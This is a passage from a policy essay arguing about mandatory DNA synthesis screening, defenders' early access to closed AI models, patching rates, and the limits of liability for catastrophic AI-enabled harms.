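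Congress could close the largest gap. NTI wants Congress to combine two pending bills into a law that covers every supplier, whoever the customer is, and to have screening programs tested against sequences designed by AI. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter for mandatory screening, published in FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). AI companies lose nothing by supporting a rule on another industry, but leaders of American DNA manufacturers also signed. Suppliers that screen orders have an interest in such a law because they now compete with firms that save money by not screening.

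Other countries also need to adopt screening. ARI (2026) notes that the European Commission has included it in a biotechnology bill. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that American rules on market access could lead foreign suppliers to screen even without a treaty, because they want American customers. A similar rule for AI models would be much weaker, because people can download a model without buying anything from its developer.

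### A head start for defenders

People who protect computer systems don't need a legal threat to adopt a better tool. In July 2026 the White House announced a group in which AI developers and providers of essential services would share information about security flaws, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026).

Early access to closed models can give defenders time to find and fix flaws before open-weight models become as capable. Anthropic's partners had Claude Mythos 5 about five months before an open-weight model matched it on some tests, though the export order interrupted their access for two weeks. This head start did not require licensing open weights.

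How much this helps depends on how quickly organisations install the fixes. If a group of companies repairs half of its remaining flaws every month, about 3% are left after five months. If it instead takes six months to repair half, 56% are left after five months. Delaying the open-weight model by another month would reduce the shares left to 1.6% and 50%. For slow organisations, money for technicians and new equipment would probably help more than a short delay in releasing a model.

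Small hospitals and water companies may not be among the partners, and some old equipment no longer gets fixes. Early access could therefore protect large companies well but leave attackers easier targets elsewhere.

### Harms too large to wait for

Supporters of licensing can object that these measures come too late when a single incident could kill millions of people. This is a good objection to relying on lawsuits. Suppose a release has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected damage is $100 million, so removing the risk would be worth up to that amount. But a developer with assets of $1 billion can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss is only $1 million. A law could require insurance, but insurers limit what they will pay, and no payment makes up for mass death. Penalties are also weak deterrents for attackers who expect to die or who have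 a government's protection.

The objection is much weaker for fraud, fake sexual images and most ransomware. These crimes hurt people badly, but they happen often enough for police, courts and companies to learn from early cases and prevent later ones. Large attacks on infrastructure fall in between, because early fixes can prevent some of them but a power company with old equipment may still be exposed.

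DNA screening comes after a model's release but takes effect before anyone is harmed, so in principle the objection doesn't apply to it. The objection still applies in practice because the American policy leaves out private buyers and older machines, and an attacker might not need synthetic DNA.

A licence can't recall a released model, which is a reason to test the next dangerous model before release and to close the gaps in screening. Gronvall also wants more money for vaccines and preparing hospitals, which would save lives in a pandemic whether it began in a laboratory or in nature.
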